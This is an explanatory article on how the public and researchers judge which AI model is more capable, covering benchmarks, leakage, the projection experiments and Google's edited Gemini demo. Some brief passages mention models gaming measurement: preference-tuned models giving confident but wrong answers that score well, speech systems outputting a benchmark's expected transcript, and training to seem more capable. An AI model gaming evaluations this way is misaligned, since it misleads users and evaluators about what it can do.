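# How laypeople judge which AI model is more capable, and why it matters

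## What it means for one AI model to be more capable than another

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what should come next, one piece at a time. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing and code, and the patterns it learns let it answer questions, summarize documents, solve mathematical problems and write software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. Their developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) release new models every few months, so anyone who uses a chatbot, pays for one or writes laws about them repeatedly has to ask whether one model is better than another.

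A model's capability is what it can do when someone sets it a task and checks the result, regardless of how pleasant or convincing its answers are. A controlled evaluation measures capability with fixed tasks, stated conditions and a scoring rule that does not depend on whether the judge liked the answer. A lay judgment is a belief about capability formed without such a test. "Lay" describes the evidence rather than the person, so a physics professor who decides after a week of chatting that one model is more capable than another has made a lay judgment.

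### How developers train and test models

After its first training, a model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions, so developers train it further. One common step is preference tuning, which trains the model to produce answers that people, or a model imitating people, rate highly. Typically, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, then adjusts the language model until its answers score highly on those predictions. This step did much to make chatbots usable, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a model can learn to give long, confident-sounding answers that score well and are factually wrong. Such answers may also persuade people who read them quickly.

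Researchers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or checks, scored in the same way for many models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, an older and widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. Any claim about reasoning has to be inferred from the score on word problems, and researchers call the soundness of that inference construct validity.

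Programming benchmarks often check answers by running them. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of a fault, along with the code from before the repair, and tries to fix it. Hidden tests check whether the fault is gone and whether everything else still works.

### Why there may be no single answer

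Suppose model A scores 90 on writing and 50 on mathematics, while model B scores 70 and 75.

| Model | Writing | Mathematics | Equal weights | Writing 80%, mathematics 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 82 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 71 |

If model A scores 90 on writing and 50 on a second task, and model B scores 70 and 75, B leads when the tasks have equal weight. A leads by 11 points when writing counts for 80 percent. If w is the weight on writing, A's total is 90w + 50(1 − w) and B's is 70w + 75(1 − w), so A leads when w is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. A novelist and an engineer could therefore agree on the scores and still disagree about which model is better, because they weight the tasks differently. One model leads under any weights only if it scores higher on every task.

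Real rankings also depend on how tasks are weighted. Chatbot Arena (later called LMArena and, since January 2026, Arena) is a public site that ranks models by visitors' blind votes between two models' answers, so the weights depend on what visitors ask. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 136,000 of its votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. Programming and software made up about 30 percent of the prompts. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. None of the eight Claude models in the data reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for processing and analyzing data, a category with few prompts and therefore little influence on the overall ranking.

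Merging many tests into one index does not remove the problem, since someone still has to choose the tests. The index described in *Included benchmarks*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, draws on 59 benchmarks to give each of 264 models a single score. That score is convenient for following the field over time but less helpful to a person whose work depends on one unusual skill. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), for example, tested six leading models on visual puzzles such as counting tangled loops. Three human participants averaged 96.1 percent, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 percent. Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding leaderboards, solved three of the 85 puzzles (3.5 percent).

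An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. A model's ceiling is the hardest thing it can do on a good try, and its floor is the easiest thing it still sometimes gets wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the floor with 544 elementary questions, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants. Among all 18 models tested, the gap between the rate of solving a family at least once and the rate of solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. These figures overstate how often a model would fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. But two people can evidently try the same model on nearly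 the same easy question and form opposite opinions of it, each based on what they saw.

### Correct, useful or impressive

Someone who calls a model better may mean that its results are correct, that it helps with their own work, or that its answers are impressive. People rarely specify which, and a model can do much better on one of these than on another.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares correctness with usefulness. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified were not good enough to accept. Some broke other code or failed to fix the fault, and others were badly written or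 ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers also accepted only 68 percent of human-written changes that the projects had in fact adopted. After adjusting for this, METR still found that the automated pass rate was about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. The models had one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get. The newest of them dates from 2025, so the size of the gap may well have changed, but a program that passes its tests can still be one that nobody wants to maintain.

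Chatbot Arena votes help show how far people judge responses by correctness rather than impression. Jung and colleagues picked out 2,143 mathematical questions with a definite answer and used two other models to check the responses. In 23 percent of cases, one response was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74 percent of the time. Their mistakes were frequent enough to matter, especially when the calculation was fiddly (taxes, discounts, square roots). In 67 percent of cases, both responses were right, yet voters still named a winner more than half the time, presumably often because of style. Even when the whole prompt was a greeting such as "hi there", voters picked a winner in 79 percent of cases.

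Saying that one model is better than another is also different from saying that it is good. A comparison requires testing both models on the same tasks, while calling a model good requires a standard, such as what a competent person would manage. Evidence can easily support one claim without the other. On the visual puzzles above, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Fable 5, but both did very poorly. The reverse happens when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the top models score near the maximum and their differences are too small to separate from measurement error. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a research collaboration, found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. A near-perfect score on one of those is decent evidence that a model is good at the task, but almost no evidence that it is better than its rivals. A user who tries one chatbot, likes it and calls it "the best" is also treating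 evidence that a model is good as evidence that it is better than others.

### Where the public gets its information

Most people never see a controlled evaluation. They learn about models from their own use (often of a free or older version), public votes, videos, news stories, a brand they already trust, or an app's place in the download charts. Download charts count installations, but these can rise because of a low price or a week of headlines. Videos show only the attempts their makers chose to keep. Personal use is probably the most informative source, since users know the task and can often check the answer, but it covers few tasks, and people seldom try a second model on the same ones.

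Test results also reach the public, mostly through companies with a commercial interest in them. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, argue that developers now establish what their models can do largely through press releases and company blog posts instead of peer-reviewed papers. The developers choose which benchmarks to highlight. Buyers then rely on these scores when deciding which coding tools to adopt, as Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) notes that benchmarks also inform investment and policy decisions. Many lay judgments therefore draw on benchmark scores received second-hand, without details of the test conditions.

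### What controlled evaluation offers, and where it fails

The main advantage of a controlled evaluation over a hunch is that other people can repeat it. Epoch AI did so with GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. OpenAI had reported 85.7 percent for GPT-5, and the rerun gave 84.5 percent with a standard error of 2.2 points, a difference well within chance. The same held for the other top models in the comparison. A rerun this precise would not catch an exaggeration of two or three points, but it rules out large ones.

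A test can be repeated and still be flawed. One flaw is leakage, which occurs when test material ends up in a model's training data. Benchmarks are often posted on the public internet, where developers also collect training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for memorized material in three models from three companies. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identification number to do so. A model that has seen this material can pass a test partly from memory, so its score reflects exposure to the test as well as skill.

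*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) presents evidence that the problem has worsened. One recent model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 75.8 percent on familiar tasks but 62.5 percent after small changes to their requirements or starting code. The paper also found base models (those that have had only their first stage of training) reproducing complete benchmark questions and their reference answers.

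Developers can also tune a model to a test without any leak. If a team runs the same benchmark after every adjustment and keeps whatever raises the score, information about the benchmark gradually enters the model's design. Engineers call pursuing scores at the expense of general ability "benchmaxxing". In speech recognition, *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found that many of the highest-scoring systems on two public benchmarks tended to output the benchmark's expected transcript even when the audio contained something else.

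Test tasks also differ from real work. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and found that fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest cannot easily tell whether a model's lead is real or just noise.

Finally, some tests are broken, often in ways that make models look worse than they are. When OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models had not solved consistently, 59.4 percent had serious flaws, such as hidden tests that required a function name the problem never mentioned. Those flawed problems made up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, so there was little left to measure. OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro,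 but later withdrew that recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, also from OpenAI, reports that leading models had gone from 23.3 to 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months, but estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken too. Ganhotra concludes that no one should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail, including checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaned-up subset.

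In one case from physics, informal experience was closer to the truth than the published scores. Physicists had reported that models were strong in practice, while benchmarks suggested that they struggled. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers checked six benchmarks by hand. One automatic grader had given zero to an answer that was algebraically identical to the reference solution. On a set of 50 condensed-matter problems, the experts kept 49 and repaired 29, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent. On another set, PHYBench, the same model moved from last of three to first.

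The change of order on PHYBench deserves less weight than the rise in scores. After correction, the three models were within three points of one another on 87 questions, and the experts had audited only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol appeared to have failed, which favors that model in the corrected comparison. It seems safe to conclude that all three models were much better at physics than their original scores had suggested, but the results don't establish which was best.

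METR sensibly recommends treating benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several. When considering a public verdict on a model, it helps to ask who judged the model, what evidence they used, what the controlled test showed, and what happened as a result. The answers mean little unless the test covered the same version of the model and the same kind of task that people had in mind.

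## What people infer from a single right or wrong answer

Someone who tries a chatbot sees how it handles a few questions and has to guess how it would handle others. Researchers have studied these guesses by showing people one or a few answers and measuring how their expectations change. Two of the main experiments suggest that people interpret an AI model's mistakes much as they would a person's. A third found that this tendency had little effect on what people would pay to use an AI tool.

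### From one question to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe people's guesses about a model with a "human generalization function". The function takes a question, the model's answer to it, and a second question, and gives how likely a person thinks the model is to get the second question right.

To measure it, they took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, one covering academic and professional subjects and the other containing tasks chosen to be hard for language models. Each participant in their online survey read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions. The survey did not name a particular model.

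Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, which seems reasonable, since a correct answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. To avoid filling the survey with such pairs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would lead people to revise their estimates. They used more and more of those pairs over seven rounds. The 18,972 judgments they collected contain far more revisions than a random sample would, so they don't show how often people generalize in everyday use.

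Errors changed beliefs more often than successes did. A fitted BERT model predicted people's reactions to 10,000 random pairs, once with the first answer right and once with it wrong. The average predicted chance that a person would revise an estimate was 0.46 after an error and 0.32 after a success. These figures are predictions rather than counts of participants, but the survey responses follow the same pattern. BERT was a fairly good predictor. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, it would rank them correctly about 81 percent of the time.

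The perceived difficulty of the first question also seemed to affect people's inferences. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about color had little predicted effect on confidence in a complex chemistry answer, but a wrong answer had a larger effect. One participant explained a revision by writing, "The LLM [large language model] had a problem with an easy question."

Inferences from a single answer can be badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly tracked the positions of players who swapped places in a soccer match. Participants who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical problem, which it got wrong. The model also calculated an economic quantity correctly but then failed a basic arithmetic question.

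### Why a more capable model can do worse in use

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, but users choose what to ask a model based on what they think it can do. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two imaginary models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly, but Model A can do nothing else. Model B also answers every multivariable calculus question correctly, yet fails every question in single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first.

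Suppose a test has 300 questions, 100 of each kind. A gets 100 right and B gets 200, including every question A gets right. Now suppose a user chooses which questions to give each model. After a short trial, the user correctly concludes that A is only good for arithmetic and gives it only those 100 questions. A gets them all right. The same user sees B solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do all the mathematics, and gives it all 300 questions. B gets 200 right, or 67 percent, so the less capable model is more accurate in use.

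B is the worse choice only if its errors do enough harm to outweigh the 100 correct answers it gave to questions A never attempted. If a correct answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts *c* points, A scores 100 and B scores 200 − 100*c*, so B is worse only if *c* is greater than 1. It probably would be for medical advice but might not be for party ideas.

The researchers prove that a reversal in accuracy is possible for any two models where one does at least as well as the other on every question, as long as the stronger model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker model gets at least one right. In their proof, a user asks the stronger model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it answers correctly. The proof does not show that reversals are common.

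The researchers scored how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight real models. In the score, *b* is a person's estimate of the chance that a model will be right. The score adds *b* for each question the model gets right and α(1 − *b*) for each one it gets wrong, then divides the sum by the highest possible total. The weight α reflects how much errors matter. Someone for whom an error does α times as much harm as a correct answer does good should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 percent when α is 1 and 99 percent when α is 99. Higher scores mean a better match, and the table shows the scores for four of the eight models.

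| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, matched people's expectations best when errors had minor consequences (0.569) and worst when they had very serious ones (0.379). It still ranked first at the 90 percent threshold and came last only at 99 percent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give users false confidence.

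GPT-4 leads at the 50 percent threshold partly because it is right more often. A person with no insight into the model who gave every question a 60 percent chance of a right answer would score 0.56 for a model that is right 80 percent of the time and 0.44 for one that is right 20 percent of the time. At the 99 percent threshold, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to the average chance of error that people gave the model on questions it got wrong. That was about 38 percent for GPT-4 and 39 percent for Alpaca, a far weaker model. The gap is tiny, and it rests on 500 sampled question pairs and on beliefs estimated by BERT. It is safer to conclude that people were overconfident in every model on the questions it got wrong, and that greater capability did not help them predict where a model would fail.

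People may be better at predicting later success when they judge other people than when they judge AI models. In a small follow-up with chemistry and logic questions, participants saw answers without knowing whether a person or an AI model had given them. Participants' confidence predicted later success better when the answers came from people. Only 15 people supplied those answers, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

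### Projecting human difficulty onto a machine

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that such errors come from human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for a person is also hard or easy for an AI model. In their theory, people think performance depends on how one general ability compares with the difficulty of the task, as an examiner does with students. The difficulty that a person perceives for the AI is λ times the human difficulty plus (1 − λ) times the true difficulty for the AI, where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection).

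A small calculation shows why a question's difficulty matters so much to an examiner. Suppose a strong student solves 96 percent of easy problems and 60 percent of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80 percent of easy problems and 20 percent of hard ones. The examiner starts out thinking a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees one answer.

| Answer seen | Chance that the student is strong |
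|---|---|
| Easy problem, wrong | 17% |
| Hard problem, wrong | 33% |
| Easy problem, right | 55% |
| Hard problem, right | 75% |

The first figure, about 17 percent, is 4/(4 + 20), because a strong student fails 4 percent of easy problems and a weak student fails 20 percent. Failing an easy problem is therefore stronger evidence of weakness than failing a hard one, and solving a hard problem is stronger evidence of ability than solving an easy one. This reasoning is sound for students, but it is misleading for an AI model unless the same problems are hard for the model and for students.

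Dreyfuss and Raux compared people with ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 percent of the problems right, against 67 percent for the average person, but its success was unrelated to how hard a problem was for people. It failed roughly one problem in five at every level of difficulty, including problems that almost everyone could do.

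The researchers then paid participants for accurate predictions. After trying each problem themselves, 222 participants predicted how a randomly chosen person had done on it, and 911 predicted how ChatGPT had done. For every 10 percentage points of added human difficulty, predicted success fell by 6.7 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success hardly changed with human difficulty.

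On average, participants expected ChatGPT to get 80 percent of the problems right, which was very close to the true figure. But they were wrong about where it would fail. They expected it to get about 90 percent of the easiest problems right and 65 percent of the hardest. So a person can judge a model's overall ability well and still trust it with the wrong tasks.

The slope was shallower for ChatGPT than for humans probably in part because participants believed that machines are better at mathematics, not because they recognized that different problems are hard for machines. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope for humans was −0.35, nearly the same as for ChatGPT. The shallower slope for ChatGPT therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people projected only partly.

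Participants also estimated the chance that the person or ChatGPT would solve one hard problem, then revised their estimate after seeing the result on another problem. As the theory predicts, a success raised confidence more if the other problem was hard, and a failure lowered it more if that problem was easy. The fitted effects imply that success on a hard problem raised confidence in ChatGPT by about 13 points more than success on an easy one, while failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. Projection can therefore raise confidence in a model as well as lower it, and in this experiment the upward effect was larger. In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux described people as overreacting to both hard successes and easy failures, and gave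 miscounting the letters in a word as an example of an easy failure.

### When projection changes what people do

Wrong beliefs matter most if they persist despite experience. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether they do, using a set of easy problems and a set of hard ones. People succeeded on 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66 percent of each. Participants made 60 practice decisions, each time giving a problem to a person or to the AI and seeing whether their choice succeeded. They then made a final choice for ten problems of each kind.

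The best plan was to use people for the easy set and the AI for the hard one, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Using the AI for everything would give 13.2, and using people for everything 10.1. Someone who projects fully will never settle on the best plan, because they assume that if the AI beats people on hard problems, it has more ability and should also beat them on easy ones. The theory therefore predicts that people will use the AI for everything or for nothing.

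The researchers varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants were given "Morgan", which had a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others were given a plain "black box". In the Morgan group, 34 percent used the AI for everything, compared with 15 percent in the black box group. Only 55 percent of the Morgan group chose the best plan, compared with 73 percent of the black box group.

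These figures come from groups of only 59 and 58 people. An earlier, larger sample also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but no rise in the share choosing the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many people in that sample misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they labeled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The reduction in over-adoption looks fairly reliable, but the improvement in decisions may depend on those labels. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, though the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

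Their third experiment moved from mathematics to a real product, Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a prepared answer that staff have checked. It typically fails by giving a good answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

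The researchers searched real conversations for pairs like this, where parents had rated both answers equally useless but one misunderstanding much more reasonable. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful answers followed by two failures, which were reasonable for one group and unreasonable for the other. Belief in the chatbot's accuracy fell 80 percent more in the group that saw unreasonable failures. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 49 percent of those who had seen reasonable failures chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of the others. Within three weeks, about 15 people in the first group (3.3 percent) and 6 in the second (1.3 percent) had used it. Because so few people did, the link choice is better evidence.

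Dewey is highly accurate overall, so its odd mistakes made people underrate it. Raux suggests that developers might give more weight in training to mistakes that damage trust. That could make a model more useful to people who would otherwise abandon it, but it could also make the model seem more capable even if it answers no more questions correctly.

Dreyfuss and Raux allow that projection may be rational. Most users know little about how a model works or what its training data contained, and a task's difficulty for humans gives them at least a starting point for judging its difficulty for the model. Learning how the model performs on each kind of task separately would eventually be more accurate, but much slower.

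### An experiment that found no clear penalty for easy mistakes

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would pay less for a tool that makes easy mistakes than for one that makes hard ones. The study used 577 US adults and a tool that turned written instructions into diagrams. Each participant watched ten demonstrations, in which the researchers made the tool fail one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

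Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. For each task the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. The bid determined only whether participants bought the chance, not how much they paid, so it made sense to bid what they thought the chance was worth. A person who expects the tool to succeed 60 percent of the time and cares only about average winnings should bid 30 cents.

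More errors lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and errors on hard ones (25 cents; p = 0.161). The researchers had preregistered a prediction that bids would be clearly lower after errors on easy diagrams.

This result is weaker evidence against projection than it may seem. The sample was large enough to reliably detect a difference of about five cents, but bids changed by only three cents when the number of errors rose from one to three. Given the margin of error, an easy-task penalty of three cents remains possible. Bids also responded little to the success rates in the demonstrations. Those rates were 90, 70 and 50 percent, which would justify bids of 45, 35 and 25 cents if participants expected the same results for themselves. Lower bids are understandable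 because participants had to write their own instructions for new diagrams, but bids fell by only 6 cents across this range instead of 20.

### Why the experiments disagree

The results may differ because the experiments measured different things. Dreyfuss and Raux mostly asked what people believed, while Anthis and colleagues asked what they would pay. The diagram experiment also measured belief by having participants rate statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after. Those ratings differed significantly depending on whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks (p = 0.036), even though the bids did not. But that was a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The distinction between beliefs and willingness to pay also can't explain the parenting experiment, where odd mistakes changed what people chose to do.

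The number of answers participants saw may be a more important difference. Those in the mathematics experiment saw one answer before revising their beliefs, whereas those in the diagram experiment saw ten. At least in the groups where the tool made up to five errors across the ten tasks, anyone who saw it fail on easy diagrams also saw it succeed on all the hard ones. Under projection, failure on an easy task lowers people's estimate of the tool's ability and success on a hard task raises it, so the two effects can cancel out.

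In the earlier example, a strong student fails the easy problem and solves the hard one with probability 0.04 × 0.60 = 0.024, and a weak student does so with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. The chance that a student with this record is strong is therefore 0.024/0.064, or 37.5 percent. For a student who solves the easy problem and fails the hard one, the probabilities are 0.96 × 0.40 = 0.384 and 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, which again give a 37.5 percent chance of being strong. So once the examiner has seen both answers, only the number of mistakes matters here. Other success rates would not balance so exactly, but the example shows that someone could project completely and still react to the diagram tool as participants did. In the parenting experiment, by contrast, both groups saw the same three successes, so nothing offset the odd mistakes.

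The type of task could also matter, because most adults have a strong sense of which school mathematics problems are easy, but few have one for diagrams. Anthis and colleagues add that the tool's failures followed a simple pattern, which participants could learn even if it didn't match their expectations. They compare this to a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but confuses no one because everyone knows what it can do. On this view, people mind unpredictable errors more than errors that a human wouldn't make. They propose testing this by making the pattern of errors harder to spot.

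Familiarity with AI is the most tentative explanation. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. Participants who read or watched such material more often showed no such difference, perhaps because they had already learned to expect strange mistakes. This result came from an exploratory analysis of many subgroups, and the question measured exposure to stories and news about AI rather than experience using it.

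### Whether people are harsher on machines

Projection differs from an older idea, algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm in favor of a less accurate human. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on it. In the first, 361 participants predicted from business students' applications how well the students had done. Some first saw how accurate a statistical model was on 15 applicants, some saw their own accuracy, some saw both, and some saw neither. All then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more applicants.

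Across the experiments, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Under projection, people apply the same standard to both, even though it doesn't suit the machine. Projection can also lead people to use an AI too much after seeing it succeed, which a faster loss of confidence would not explain.

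Recent evidence for a general bias against machines is mixed. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of eight successes and failures, and told them the source was an AI model, a human forecaster or a roll of dice. A higher success rate raised expectations most for the human, less for the AI and least for the dice. Participants later learned whether they had done well or badly, then chose a source for a final round. The feedback did not affect reliance on AI and on humans differently. People seem to have regarded the AI as something like a forecaster with its own skills, though less so than a person.

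People often reject correct advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point as they identified airplanes with AI advice. It reports algorithm aversion, defined as rejecting correct advice, at rates of 45.1 percent for the public and 44.4 percent for the West Point sample. Some participants may have rejected the advice because they trusted their own eyes, so the figures don't isolate a dislike of algorithms.

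### From judging one model to choosing between two

GPT-4, Llama-2 and the version of ChatGPT that took the mathematics test all date from 2023, so their scores don't show what AI can do now. But these experiments studied how people make inferences, and those habits may change much more slowly than the models. Neither Anthis and colleagues nor Herold and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments with a current model, so it is uncertain how strongly people project today, after several more years of using chatbots.

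Projection misleads people only where different tasks are hard for people and for AI. This is still true of the visual puzzles described earlier, which people nearly always solved and the best models mostly failed. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) argues that a model with such uneven abilities can be very good on average and still hard to use productively, because users can't tell how reliable it will be on a given task. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate people in research, warns that researchers, too, may expect a model's performance to carry over between related tasks as a person's would. For example, a model that can define a metaphor may be poor at recognizing one.

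These experiments measured beliefs about one model, or a choice between an AI and a human, rather than judgments about which of two AI models was more capable, so applying them to such comparisons requires a further inference. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent, their errors are independent, and a user gives both the same question. Only the better model will be right 18 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.2), and only the worse model 8 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.8). In the other 74 percent of cases, both are right or both are wrong. So when only one model is right, it will be the worse one about 31 percent of the time. If the question is one that any child could answer, projection will make that misleading result especially convincing.

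## Staged demonstrations and viral mistakes: the Gemini video and the letters in strawberry

People often see only chatbot answers that someone else has selected, instead of asking their own questions. Companies release videos of their models succeeding, and social media users share screenshots of models failing at something a child could do. Both can be genuine, but viewers can't learn much about how often a model succeeds without knowing how many other attempts there were.

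### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023, Google released a video called "Hands on with Gemini" to promote its new model. A person shows objects to a camera and talks about them, and the AI seems to respond immediately, by voice, to what it sees and hears. It works out what a rubber duck is made of after hearing that the duck squeaks, follows a ball hidden under one of three moving cups, and seems to invent a geography game when the person puts down a world map. The video had 1.6 million YouTube views when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

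Google confirmed to the BBC that Gemini had not responded to voice or video. Staff had given it still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In the duck segment, they showed Gemini a picture, asked about the material, and then typed that the duck squeaked when squeezed.

Google had published much of this itself. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), posted on Google's developer blog the day the video was released, shows how much help the model received. Given only a photo of a fist, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognized rock, paper, scissors when the team showed it three hand positions together and hinted that they came from a game. For the cup trick, the team numbered the cups, told Gemini where the ball started, and worked through two swaps before asking about a third. Chen adds that Gemini sometimes failed when the person swapped two empty cups, but gives no success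 rate.

The map game differed most from what viewers saw. In the video, the person asks the AI to come up with a game idea, but according to Chen, the typed prompt already contained the rules, followed by examples of a right and a wrong guess. Gemini did produce a clue about kangaroos and koalas and could tell which country a finger was pointing at, but it hadn't invented the game.

A note with the video said only that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. Google vice president Sissie Hsiao called the video "completely real" in an interview for *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023). Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead Google's AI research, said that the prompts and outputs were real but that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like", as quoted in Windows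 Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand*. Vinyals's description is more accurate. The model had produced the answers, but viewers had good reason to think it had done so live and without hints.

The public could not yet test Gemini's abilities for themselves, though Chen wrote that developers would soon be able to try it with their own pictures and text. He added that the first version would not include one feature shown in the post, answers that mix text with newly generated images. The BBC concluded that Gemini's capabilities were very similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-4 and that it was unclear which was more advanced. A journalist made that assessment from Google's account, without a test, but it was far more modest than the impression the video gave.

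### How many takes a good video needs

A successful take proves that a model can do a task at least once under the conditions of the recording. How much more it shows depends on the number of takes. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time therefore has about an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten takes.

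| Success rate per take | At least one success in 10 takes | At least one success in 50 takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a viewer thinks a model is equally likely to have a success rate of 20 or 90 percent. If the viewer sees it succeed on its only try, the chance that its success rate is 90 percent rises from 50 to 82 percent (0.9/1.1). If the company recorded ten takes and showed one success, the chance rises only to 53 percent, because even a model with a 20 percent success rate would probably have succeeded at least once.

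Choosing the best take can also make the worse model look more capable. If a model succeeds 20 percent of the time and its company films ten takes, the company has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one good clip. A rival that films one take of a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance.

Success rates therefore matter more than examples, especially when a company can generate many examples. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests of Google DeepMind's video generator, Veo 3, across more than 18,000 videos. Veo 3 could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without training on those tasks. With that many videos, though, a model could solve a maze at least once even if it nearly always failed.

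### The same model under two sets of conditions

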